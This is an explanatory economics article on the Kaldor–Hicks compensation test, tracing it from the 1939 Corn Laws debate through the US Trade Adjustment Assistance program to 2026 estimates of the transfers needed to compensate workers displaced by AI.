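# The Kaldor–Hicks Compensation Argument Applied to Workers Displaced by AI

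## The 1939 compensation test and the repeal of the Corn Laws

The Kaldor–Hicks argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI will add enough output for those who gain from it to compensate displaced workers in full and still be better off. Those who accept the argument therefore count AI as an economic improvement, even if nobody compensates the workers.

Displacement here means that workers lose their jobs, or earnings in them, because a machine or an import has replaced their work. The argument is named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who in 1939 published a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

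### The quarrel over the Corn Laws

Allan Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, that many nineteenth-century economists thought one could in theory measure each person's well-being and add it up across a society. They considered a policy good if it raised the total.

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932), a professor at the London School of Economics, argued that nobody can scientifically weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* quotes his statement that there is "no means of testing the magnitude of A's satisfaction as compared with ...". People make such comparisons every day, but Robbins regarded them as conventions. His argument also denied scientific standing to the familiar case for taxing the rich to help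 the poor, that an extra pound means more to a poor person.

Economists could still give advice about means. Robbins gave the example of a tariff on wheat. If the aim of policy is to satisfy consumers, an economist can call the tariff wasteful, but if the aim is to secure the food supply in case of war, the economist cannot call it wasteful merely because it makes consumers poorer.

The economist Roy Harrod doubted that his profession could work under this restriction, and in 1938 he replied with the example of the Corn Laws, which taxed grain imports into Britain until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer, and economists had long approved of it. But as the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* summarises Harrod's point, to claim that the community gained more than the landlords lost, one has to treat the people affected as equal in some sense,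 and Robbins had ruled that out as science. Almost every policy hurts somebody, so the ban would apply to almost every policy, and Harrod concluded that the economist as an adviser was "completely stultified". Robbins returned to the example in 1981. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of this branch of economics, he said that he would defend repeal by appeal to wider markets and greater liberty of choice, a defence based on a value rather than a measurement.

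Kaldor answered in a four-page note, and Glick and Lozada (2025) reprint its central passage in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*. Kaldor argued that when a policy raises total real income, it is possible to make everybody better off, or at least to make some people better off and nobody worse off. Economists can show this without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, because they compare each person's new position only with that person's old one. They don't have to prove that nobody will lose, only that the rest of the community would still be better off after compensating those who do. Whether the landlords should actually receive the money was "a political question", and their fate was "wholly irrelevant" to the argument for free trade.

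Hicks (1939) took up the idea three months later in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He considered a change acceptable if it "will allow of compensation being paid" and still show a net advantage. Under a second form of the test, which HET Website also traces to Hicks, a change passes if the losers could not afford to bribe the gainers into giving it up.

Hicks agreed with Kaldor that no general principle settles whether the losers should receive compensation, but he was less comfortable leaving the matter there. He wrote that most past reforms had gone through without compensation, and that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He advised economists to consider each reform together with some measure of compensation and to judge their combined effects.

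In a 1939 footnote, Hicks, one of the test's two founders, described the "hard-boiled" attitude of refusing all compensation because the losers ought to have allowed for the risk. He thought this argument was probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. He therefore leaned against compensating workers displaced by an invention, though his reasoning depends on their having been able to see the risk when they chose their trade.

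### Gains of 100 and losses of 40

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A change that passes the Kaldor–Hicks test is a *potential* Pareto improvement, because it would become an actual one if the winners fully compensated the losers.

The compensating variation is the sum of money that would return a person to their previous level of well-being after a change. *Welfare Economics* uses the price of oranges as an example. If the price falls from six cents to four, the compensating variation is the most a buyer would pay for the right to buy at four. If the price rises from six cents to nine, it is the least the buyer would accept for having to pay nine. For a displaced worker, the sum may exceed the lost pay because it has to cover whatever else the job was worth to that person.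 It may also be less than the lost pay if the worker buys things that the new technology has made cheaper.

Suppose AI brings owners and customers a gain of 100 and workers a loss of 40, both measured as compensating variations. If the gainers pay the workers P, the gainers are left with 100 − P and the workers with P − 40.

| Payment to workers | Owners and customers | Workers | Pareto improvement? | Passes the Kaldor–Hicks test? |
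|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | −40 | No | Yes |
| 20 | +80 | −20 | No | Yes |
| 40 | +60 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 70 | +30 | +30 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0 | +60 | Yes | Yes |

Any payment above 40 and below 100 leaves both groups better off. The last column never changes because the test does not depend on the payment. If the workers get nothing, they lose 40, but the change still passes because the gains exceed the losses by 60.

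The table assumes that a payment costs the gainers exactly what the workers receive. But governments usually have to raise the money with distorting taxes, which change how much people work, save or invest, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. If each unit delivered to workers cost the gainers 1.5, full compensation would take 60 of the 100. If it cost them more than 2.5, the gain could not cover the loss. Hicks recognized this problem and expected it to rule out many reforms with only small gains. Antràs, de Gortari and Itskhoki (2016) raise the same problem for trade in *Globalization, Inequality and Welfare*, and also ask how much compensation actually takes place.

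### Two apples and one loaf

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test is flawed because a change and its reversal can both pass it. His case has two people and two goods, and the change leaves more of one good and less of the other. The same problem can be shown in a small example with whole apples and loaves.

In state 1, Adam has two apples and Eve has one loaf. In state 2, Adam has one apple and Eve has two loaves. Each would most like to have one apple and one loaf, and prefers two of their own good to one.

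In state 1, Adam has two apples and Eve has one loaf. In state 2, Adam has one apple and Eve has two loaves. The move from state 1 to state 2 passes the test because Eve could give Adam a loaf. She would be no worse off than in state 1, with one loaf, and he would be better off, with an apple and a loaf, which he prefers to two apples. The move from state 2 to state 1 also passes, because Adam could give Eve an apple. He would be no worse off than in state 2, with one apple, and she would be better off, with one of each, which she prefers to two loaves. By the same test, each state is better than the other.

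The problem with the test is that it compares the starting state as it actually is with the other state as it might be after any redistribution. This gives the other state an advantage, which passes to the original state if the change is assessed in reverse.

Scitovsky proposed a double test, under which a change counts as an improvement only if it passes the compensation test and the move back fails it. This leaves Adam and Eve's two states unranked, which avoids the contradiction. But the remedy is incomplete. According to HET Website, William Gorman proved in 1955 that the double test can rank one state above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

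Paul Samuelson had already objected in 1950 that the double test still depends on who happens to hold what. If Eve, who prefers a loaf to an apple, makes her gift in state 2, Adam has one of each and she has one loaf. This distribution passes the double test against state 1, since no way of sharing out two apples and one loaf would leave both of them as well off. Yet society has the same one apple and two loaves that failed the test before the gift. On Samuelson's own test, a new state is better only if, for every way of sharing out the old goods, some way of sharing out the new ones would leave everyone better off. That removes the paradoxes, but the test cannot rank a great many changes.

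In practice economists seldom look for gifts of this kind. They add up compensating variations, gains as plus and losses as minus, and take a positive total to mean that the gainers could pay. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can mislead even when the quantity of every good stays the same and only its distribution changes, provided that relative prices change too. The reason takes a few steps:

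1. Call the old distribution x and the new one y, and value everything at the prices that hold at y. Adam's compensating variation is the cost of his new bundle of goods minus the least he would have to spend, at those prices, to be as well off as he was at x.
2. That least sum cannot exceed the cost of his old bundle, because buying the old bundle again would do the job. So his compensating variation is at least the cost of the new bundle minus the cost of the old one.
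3. The same holds for Eve. Between them they hold the same goods at x and at y, so when the two are added the costs cancel, and the sum of their compensating variations is at least zero.
4. The sum is above zero if either of them could now reach the old level of well-being more cheaply, by buying more of whatever has become cheap.

The same argument holds with x and y swapped, so the total is positive for a move in either direction, even though there is nothing extra to share. In The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Feldman calls this inconsistency "the rule, not the exception" when relative prices change and people substitute one good for another.

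Adding up money gains is safe if there is only one good, if relative prices stay the same, if people do not switch to what has become cheaper, or if everyone has the same tastes and would spend extra income in the same proportions. A major technology fits these conditions poorly because it makes some goods and some kinds of work cheaper relative to others. AI may still pass even Samuelson's test if an economy with AI can make everything it made before and more. But an estimate of AI's net gain in dollars is the kind of sum Boadway studied, and the more relative prices change, the weaker a positive total is as evidence that the winners could compensate the losers. Feldman advises applied economists to hope that the price changes are not too large and "make a leap of faith".

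### If nobody pays

The moral objection to the Kaldor–Hicks test is that it does not require the gainers to compensate the losers. If the gainers do pay, the change and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, which can be recommended without the test. If they do not pay, the losers are worse off, and the fact that the gainers could have compensated them gives them no reason to accept the test's result.

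Writers usually credit this dilemma to the economist Amartya Sen, but its second half is older. In 1950 Ian Little doubted that many people in England would say wealth had increased if the rich became so much richer that they could overcompensate the poor, but did not do so. According to the HET Website, William Baumol, Melvin Reder and Samuelson made the same point in the 1940s. Glick and Lozada describe the problem as a logical error, since "A and B together are good" does not imply that A is good. For example, it is fine to take a car from a dealer and pay for it, but not to take it without paying.

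The test also makes a value judgment. Hendren (2020) notes that it is mathematically the same as giving every person's dollar equal weight. In the example, anyone who thinks a dollar matters more than two and a half times as much to a displaced worker as to an owner will consider the change a loss if the workers are not compensated, and the test cannot show that this view is wrong.

Kaldor's defence was that the test concerns efficiency, and that distribution is for politics. Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, denies that the two can be separated so neatly. Suppose Mary values her apple at 50 cents, John values it at a dollar, and he buys it for 75 cents. Measured in money, moving the apple adds 50 cents of value and the payment merely redistributes. Measured in apples, the payment adds value and moving the apple merely redistributes, because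 the 75 cents are worth three quarters of an apple to John and one and a half apples to Mary, while the apple is worth one apple to each. Which half of the bargain counts as "efficiency" therefore depends on the unit of account. Ellerman's argument undercuts the habit of recommending one half and leaving the other to somebody else. It does not show that the whole bargain is bad, since both people gain from it.

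Another defence gives up on compensation altogether. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?*, a Mercatus Center paper, argues that people who lose work to imports bear an ordinary cost of taking part in a competitive economy and have lost nothing they were entitled to keep. Anyone who accepts this has an answer to the displaced worker, but that answer does not depend on whether the gainers could pay, so it does not support the Kaldor–Hicks test.

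The compensation test may have been easier to accept because the first losers it was applied to were landlords. Lozada (2021), in a draft paper, compares them with the industrial workers who lost from free trade in the late twentieth century. He argues that both groups had by then lost most of their political and economic power. The US Constitution entitles owners to compensation when the government takes their property, but Lozada points out that workers were never strong enough to win a similar clause for jobs. The United States instead offered workers who lost jobs to imports retraining and income support through a program called Trade Adjustment Assistance.

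### Losing once and losing every time

According to HET Website, Hicks answered the complaint about uncompensated losers in a 1941 article. He argued that a single change may leave some people worse off, but if a society keeps adopting changes that pass the test, the losers from one change will gain from another and may come out ahead in the long run.

Hicks's reply works only if losses do not keep falling on the same people. Suppose ten changes in a row each give one of two groups 100 and cost the other 40. If the groups take turns winning, each gains 500 and loses 200, so both finish 300 up. If the same group loses every time, it finishes 400 down and the other finishes 1,000 up. The total gain is 600 in both cases, and all ten changes pass the compensation test in both. The offsetting gains must also come within a person's lifetime, since a gain thirty years later is of little use to someone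 who loses a job at 55.

Little answered that nothing guarantees people will take turns gaining and losing. Radomysler warned in 1946 that constant use of the test might shrink the purchasing power of the poor. In a late interview that Glick and Lozada quote, Samuelson said that most economists have relied on "a vague law of large numbers", the belief that gains and losses even out. He thought that the classical economist David Ricardo had relied on it too. Ricardo had come to accept that an invention can lower real wages, but he never favoured slowing invention, presumably because he trusted that chance would favour wages in the long run. Samuelson called this "a comfortable wishful guess". Hicks himself had lost confidence by 1975, when he wrote that he could not readily see why "potential welfare" should interest anyone.

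Ricardo's change of mind belongs to an older debate over "compensation theory", which uses "compensation" in a different sense from Kaldor and Hicks. According to this theory, machines that displace workers also lead to new jobs for them elsewhere through the ordinary working of markets. Robbins took a view close to this in a footnote. He saw no reason to expect permanent unemployment from rationalisation, the reorganisation of industry to save costs, unless wages were above their equilibrium level. In Kaldor and Hicks, compensation is money that passes from gainers to losers. Displaced workers may still have a loss to be compensated if the new jobs pay much less than the old ones. The 40 in the example would fall to zero only if the older theory held in full, with new work as good as the old and no costly wait for it.

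## What US workers displaced by trade were paid

Economists first used the Kaldor–Hicks test to defend free trade, and for sixty years the United States ran a program, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), to compensate workers harmed by it. TAA is therefore the precedent people cite most often when they ask whether winners who could compensate losers would actually do so.

### Twenty-six applications

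The idea came from the steelworkers' union, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history of the program by Jacob Leibenluft. The union's president, David McDonald, proposed it in 1954 to a commission on foreign economic policy, which voted it down 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, turned a similar plan into a bill. As president he made it part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, and the unions accepted lower tariffs in return.

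Together with ordinary unemployment insurance, the allowances could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for workers in training. To qualify, workers had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that a trade agreement had caused the imports. In more than six years the government received 26 applications and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969, and by the 1970s unions were calling the program "burial insurance".

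Congress loosened the standard in 1974 and required a decision within 60 days. The government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, about half of them in 1980 alone. In 1981 President Reagan and Congress cut the allowances, officials judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15 percent.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) describes how a claim worked in later years. Laid-off workers, or someone acting for them, petitioned the Department of Labor. A case investigator decided whether the plant had lost sales to imports, had moved production abroad, or had supplied or bought from a firm affected in one of those ways. If so, every worker the plant laid off in the relevant period could claim. Over the life of the program, the department approved 60.6 percent of petitions. Workers whose claims succeeded received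 free training and up to three years of unemployment benefits, but they had to stay in training to keep the extended benefits.

Between 2009 and 2022 the program spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each, and annual spending stayed below $1 billion. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?* quotes an estimate that the expansion of trade between 1950 and 2016 added roughly $2.1 trillion a year to the US economy. A billion dollars is less than 0.05% of that. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the gain built up over 66 years and the spending went to recent layoffs, but the gainers could clearly have paid much more.

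The Trade Adjustment Assistance program lapsed on July 1, 2022, because Congress did not renew it. Since then the government has not been allowed to investigate new claims, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). It also cannot help workers who were already certified but still had their jobs on that date, including about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee. People kept filing petitions, and by March 2025 the department held 1,147 that it could not investigate, covering 192,296 workers. The department shut its online petition system that May but still accepts petitions by fax and email.

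Congress still funds benefits for people who were already in the program, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Trump administration has proposed ending those benefits too. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), would set new rules for petitions and for which groups qualify.

### The China shock

The program faced its hardest test after the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the upheaval that followed in manufacturing towns.

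In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured the effects of Chinese imports by comparing local labor markets. Places specialize in different industries, so the rise in imports hit some hard and others barely at all. But imports also depend on American demand, which could affect local jobs directly. The economists therefore used the growth in other rich countries' imports from China to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's own rise.

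Between 1990 and 2007, rising imports raised unemployment, lowered wages and reduced the number of people in the labor force in the places more exposed to import competition. This competition explained a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment. Public payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and health care also rose sharply in those places, but they came largely through programs for old age, illness and ordinary unemployment, which were not designed to restore lost wages.

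*The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that wages and labor force participation stayed low for at least a decade in places exposed to Chinese imports. Exposed workers changed jobs more often and earned less over their lifetimes, and the expected job growth in other industries had not appeared. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extended the analysis to 2019, nine years after the surge in imports had levelled off, and still found lower employment and lower income per person. These findings are strong evidence against the old "compensation theory" that markets make up for such losses.

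Some economists think the estimates are too high. According to a critique published by AEI, a Washington think tank, the estimated effect tends to shrink by more than half when later studies correct problems in the original analysis. One complaint is that the 2013 study combined data from the years of the shock with data from the 1990s, before the shock began.

TAA covered too few workers for even a much smaller shock. Equitable Growth compares the economists' estimate of up to 2 million lost jobs with the number of workers TAA covered from 2004 to 2006, which averaged about 130,000 a year. Fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The comparison is rough because the first number is a total, while the second is annual and includes workers displaced by imports from any country. But over those three years TAA covered about 390,000 workers, less than half of 2 million.

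### What the help was worth

For decades most evaluators thought that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had not helped even the minority of workers it reached. The best-known study, summarized by Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet in 2012 for the research firm Mathematica, compared TAA recipients with unemployed workers who had not taken part. After four years the recipients had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had given up so much pay while training that their total income was lower, even including benefits. The researchers estimated the net loss to society, including the cost of government services, at $53,802 per participant.

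Such comparisons can mislead because people who enter TAA may have had worse prospects from the start, in ways that no survey records. In a 2018 paper, Benjamin Hyman addressed this problem by using differences among Labor Department investigators, some of whom approved petitions much more readily than others did for the same industry. Whether workers got help therefore depended partly on which investigator handled their petition, which let Hyman compare otherwise similar workers using 20 years of census data. Equitable Growth reports that in his results, workers who retrained through TAA earned $50,000 more over ten years, after forgoing roughly $10,000 while they trained. The gains faded with time only in states where training was short.

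The two results can be partly reconciled. The Mathematica study followed workers for four years, which covers nearly all the pay that trainees give up but only part of what they gain later, and those workers were looking for jobs during the Great Recession. Its researchers acknowledged both problems, as well as possible hidden differences between the groups. Hyman's design deals better with those differences, but its results strictly apply only to workers whose petitions a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would refuse. An earlier study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci is consistent with both results. They found no benefit to recipients overall, but the recipients who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work. Most likely, long, good training helped, and much of the rest did little beyond helping workers pay their bills for a while.

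Workers aged 50 and over could instead choose wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A worker who had earned $50,000 and took a new job at $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Total payments could not exceed $10,000, and anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

Hyman and colleagues studied this scheme using records of 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms, comparing people just over 50 with people just under. Because disability insurance rules also change at 50, they subtracted the difference at that age among workers whose TAA petitions the government had refused. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than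 those just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner, and the researchers found no sign that workers had accepted lower wages to do so.

The government also gained money overall, because the extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the insurance payments. That may not hold on a larger scale. Fewer than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants qualified for the scheme, and if it covered far more of them, they would compete with one another for the same jobs.

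A Canadian trial paid a more generous 75 percent of the wage gap but had only modest effects, partly because participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that in Virginia, wage insurance and TAA training may lead to similar employment and earnings in the long run.

However, wage insurance provided little compensation. If the worker in the example keeps earning $40,000 a year for ten years, the loss is $100,000, and the insurance covers $10,000 of it. The average recipient got about $5,600, and only about 30,000 people received any payment between 2009 and 2021.

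### Whether anything was owed

Donald Boudreaux, in *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?*, thinks the United States did not owe these workers special payment. He sees no special difference between losing a job to imports and losing one to other economic changes. A cheaper way of making aluminum in California can put an Ohio steelworker out of work, just as Brazilian steel can. Some men lost work when women entered the labor market in large numbers, and hardly anyone thinks women should have had to compensate them.

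Boudreaux illustrates Hicks's long-run argument with a poker game in which the house gives every player so much new money that anyone who stays long enough ends up richer. His example is a worker who loses a job in a television factory in 1970. Exports probably helped create that job, and over the next forty years foreign competition lets the worker buy cheaper clothes and better cars.

DeMartino (2015), in *Harming Irreparably*, replies that such a game also requires every loss to be small, and that in practice people have not taken turns at losing. He argues that investors and high earners in the United States gained from successive rounds of trade liberalization, and then from financial deregulation and tax changes, while displaced workers generally did not find jobs that paid as well.

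He also doubts that money can repair every harm. A person who loses a job may also lose confidence, health and a place in the community, and the Kaldor–Hicks test rests on the assumption that some sum would make up for all of it. DeMartino rejects the test for these reasons, but he does not conclude that economists must oppose every policy that hurts someone.

The research on China favors DeMartino on the facts. Lower lifetime earnings and a local slump of a decade or more are hard to call one bad round. Boudreaux concedes that some workers never recovered their old pay and thinks it highly unlikely that trade left them worse off over a lifetime, but his main evidence is an average gain per household, which doesn't show what happened to those workers. His point about causes is harder to answer. If the harm lies in losing the job, a steelworker displaced by aluminum is harmed as much as one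 displaced by imports from Brazil. That is a reason to treat them alike, but it supports helping both at least as well as it supports helping neither.

### Proving that AI took the job

Even for trade, the cause of a layoff was hard to establish. Investigators could demand confidential company records, but according to Hyman and colleagues, investigators still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of imports and automation at the same firm. Hyman's 2018 study was possible only because investigators looking at the same industry reached very different decisions.

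Job losses will probably be harder to attribute to AI than to trade. Officials count imports at the border, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the work companies hand to software. Companies' own explanations can also be ambiguous. Brookings reports that Meta cited a shift to AI as its reason for laying off 8,000 people, which could mean that AI now does their work or that Meta would rather spend their salaries on computing. Claims for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) also usually began with a layoff at a particular plant. If a firm uses AI to avoid hiring, someone goes without work, but there is no layoff on which to base a petition.

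Equitable Growth therefore favors better support for all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with extra help for those who face unusual harm. This would avoid paying a professional who loses a job to AI far more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. It would also save time, since TAA applicants often waited months or years for help. In 1973, President Nixon wanted to replace TAA with more generous unemployment benefits for everyone. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would broaden ordinary unemployment insurance.

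Aid that doesn't depend on why workers lost their jobs may have a drawback. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that US counties with more successful petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) were less likely to ask for protection from imports. People who gain from a change have a reason to pay for aid that reduces opposition to it, and a general benefit may reduce that opposition less.

Officials can pay wage insurance without establishing why a worker lost a job, since they only have to know the old wage and the new one. But it pays nothing until the worker finds another job, and the evidence for it comes from people around 50 in an economy where other employers were still hiring. If AI also takes over the work displaced workers would have moved into, they will have no new wage to top up. Retraining has a similar weakness, because someone has to know which occupations will still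 need people when the course ends.

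## Whether AI's gains could cover workers' losses: the 2026 estimates

The United States paid workers displaced by trade a small fraction of what those who gained from trade could have afforded. In 2026, several economists estimated in advance what it would cost to compensate workers displaced by AI.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, about 60 percent in the United States. A common fear is that AI will cut this share so far that workers become poorer even as the country becomes richer. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that workers' income is the labor share multiplied by GDP, so workers can earn just as much from a smaller share of a much larger economy.

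He measures gains and losses against a no-AI path, the course he assumes the economy would follow without AI. On that path GDP per person grows by 2 percent a year and the labor share stays at 60 percent. The transfer that keeps total labor income on the path, as a share of GDP with AI, is:

old labor share × (GDP without AI ÷ GDP with AI) − new labor share

If the result is negative, workers as a group need no transfer.

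In his fast-growth case, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year for ten years, so GDP ends up (1.10 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰, or about 2.13, times what it would have been. Workers would need 60 ÷ 2.13, or 28.2 percent, of this larger GDP to earn as much as they would have without AI. AI has cut their share to 22.9 percent, so the transfer is 5.3 percent of GDP. The owners of capital could easily afford it. If GDP without AI is 100, they would have received 40 without AI, and with AI they have about 153 left after paying the transfer.

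His other two cases are milder. With growth of 2.1 percent and a labor share of 56.6 percent, the transfer is 2.7 percent of GDP. With growth of 4.1 percent and a labor share of 51.4 percent, no transfer is needed.

The low figure for the fast case depends on growth being rapid when the labor share collapses. If the labor share fell to 22.9 percent but growth reached only 5 percent, the same formula would give a transfer of 22 percent of GDP. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution would become very difficult if AI displaced most labor and growth stayed ordinary.

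### Accountants and electricians

The formula also treats all workers as one group, so an electrician's raise can offset an accountant's lost pay. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) divide US workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62.4 percent, and all others. In their model, AI takes over or speeds up tasks only in cognitive occupations, and people who lose those jobs must look for work, mostly in the other group.

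The economists model modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030 but assign them no probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, with no human worker involved in nine tenths of that, and creates no new tasks for people. GDP is 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labor share falls to 45.2 percent. Total labor income barely changes, and Tabarrok's formula puts the compensating transfer at only about 0.1 percent of GDP.

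Yet cognitive occupations pay 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI and employ 21.5 percent fewer people than in mid-2026, so their total wage bill is 31 percent lower. Wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher, because labor there has become scarce. The loss to be made good is the labor share, times the cognitive share of it, times the fall:

0.60 × 0.624 × 0.31 ≈ 11.6 percent of GDP without AI

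Dividing by 1.324 converts this to about 9 percent of actual GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the paper's companion website, puts GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion, so the transfer would be about $3.9 trillion a year. In the substantial scenario, the same calculation gives 1.6 percent of GDP, or nearly $600 billion. By comparison, Trade Adjustment Assistance cost less than $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2022.

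| GDP without AI = 100 | Without AI | With AI, no transfer | With AI and transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers | 37.4 | 25.8 | 37.4 |
| Everyone else, including owners of capital | 62.6 | 106.6 | 95.0 |
| Total | 100 | 132.4 | 132.4 |

Korinek and colleagues write that the transfer would leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. They probably subtracted the transfer from the GDP gain (32.4 − 11.6 = 20.8). But the GDP gain is already net of the cognitive workers' loss, so this subtracts the loss twice. After the transfer, everyone else goes from 62.6 to 95.0, a gain of about 52 percent.

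Not all of the gain in GDP is available to spend, because some of it goes to replacing worn-out capital. In this scenario the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. If GDP without AI is set at 100, replacement takes about 17 without AI and about 27 with it, so the gain of 32.4 shrinks to about 23. Somebody also has to save or borrow the money for the extra machines, and lenders expect a return.

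The 9 percent is a rough figure for other reasons too. The 62.4 percent is a share of jobs, and since managers and professionals earn more than average, their share of pay is probably higher. On the other hand, people who moved to other occupations account, in effect, for more than a third of the missing cognitive jobs, and in the model they immediately earn the higher wage there. If that were realistic, they would need no compensation, but the paper cites evidence that displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

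The size of the transfer also depends on how quickly pay falls. If wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately, they would drop by 42 percent with hardly any extra unemployment, and the transfer would be about 12 percent of GDP. If wages were very rigid, unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24 percent and the transfer would be about 8 percent of GDP.

According to Anthropic, economists who reviewed a draft noted that the model does not follow individual workers. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink. The lack of data on individuals matters most for compensation, because restoring a group's total pay does not help a laid-off member unless the money reaches that person.

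### When compensation costs almost as much as the gain

Workers' losses could be harder to cover if AI brings less technical progress. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the technical progress of their substantial scenario with the job losses of their extreme one, in which AI automates 90 percent of the work it affects, no new tasks appear, and displaced workers struggle to change occupations. They also assume that the economy adds capital slowly. GDP is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and keeping cognitive workers' income on its no-AI path would take a transfer equal to 84 percent of the GDP gain.

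Weak productivity gains are half of the explanation. When a machine takes over a task, the worker loses the whole wage for it, but the economy gains only the saving in cost. If a machine does for $95 what a worker did for $100, the worker loses $100 and the economy gains $5. Economists call automation with small savings "so-so" automation. In the scenario considered here, the saving is about 36 percent at the prices that would hold without AI, compared with 55 percent in the extreme scenario.

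The effect on workers also depends on how quickly the supply of capital can grow. Automation makes firms want more computers and other equipment. If suppliers can build this equipment quickly, its price stays low and competition passes most of the savings from automation on to workers, whose wages buy more. Otherwise, firms bid up the price of existing equipment, and the gain goes to those who already own it. In the extreme scenario, slow growth in capital turns a 9.7 percent rise in the average wage into a 9.2 percent fall and cuts the GDP gain from 32.4 to 21.3 percent.

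Full compensation would take a little under half of what everyone else gains. The workers' loss is about 6 percent of what GDP would be without AI, and everyone else's gain is about 13 percent. The 84 percent figure makes compensation look harder than it is because here too the GDP gain is already net of the workers' loss. If transfers cost nothing, the Kaldor–Hicks test applied to income would only require total income to rise after worn-out capital is replaced.

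### Retirement, new entrants and a tax shift

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, welcomed the Anthropic paper but thought it overstated how hard adjustment would be. He extended its model to ten years and found that only the modest scenario would require a transfer to workers as a whole.

He also argued that an economy's mix of occupations can change without individual workers switching occupations. For example, when an accountant retires, a young person who might have replaced her can train as a nurse instead, and neither becomes unemployed. He conceded that this would help little by 2030, and would help mid-career workers least, because they are too old to start again easily and too young to retire. But it means the number of people to compensate could be well below the number of jobs lost, especially if the change takes a decade.

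Tabarrok also proposes compensating workers by taxing them less. Suppose the government cuts taxes on labor by a dollar and raises a dollar from a tax on consumption. He assumes that in the long run workers' share of consumption equals their share of GDP. At a labor share of 45 percent, workers save a dollar in labor taxes and pay 45 cents of the consumption tax, so they gain 55 cents. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would therefore give workers 2.75 percent of GDP without raising total revenue.

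That would help workers as a group, but it is poorly targeted at those who lost. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn about 43 percent of all pay. If the tax relief is proportional to pay and the new tax is proportional to income, they would receive about 1.2 percent of GDP, while they need 9 percent. Most of the rest would go to workers whose wages had risen by a third. The unemployed would pay the consumption tax and get nothing from the tax cut, and Tabarrok agrees that they would need direct payments. In response to the paper's remark that transfers on this scale have no precedent, he points to large payments that governments have made before.

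The tax base would also shrink during the shift. Federal payroll taxes now raise about 6 percent of GDP, but at the same rates they would raise about 4.5 percent if the labor share fell to 45 percent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that revenue from taxes on labor and consumption may fall just when redistribution is most needed.

### The cost of collecting the money

Taxes that distort behavior make each dollar of compensation cost the gainers more than a dollar, so they can fully compensate the losers only if their gain covers the higher cost. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose 11.6 and everyone else gains about 44, so the gainers could pay up to $3.80 for each dollar that reaches a loser. Subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital lowers this limit to about $2.90. In the 84 percent case, the limit is only $2.20, even before subtracting that cost.

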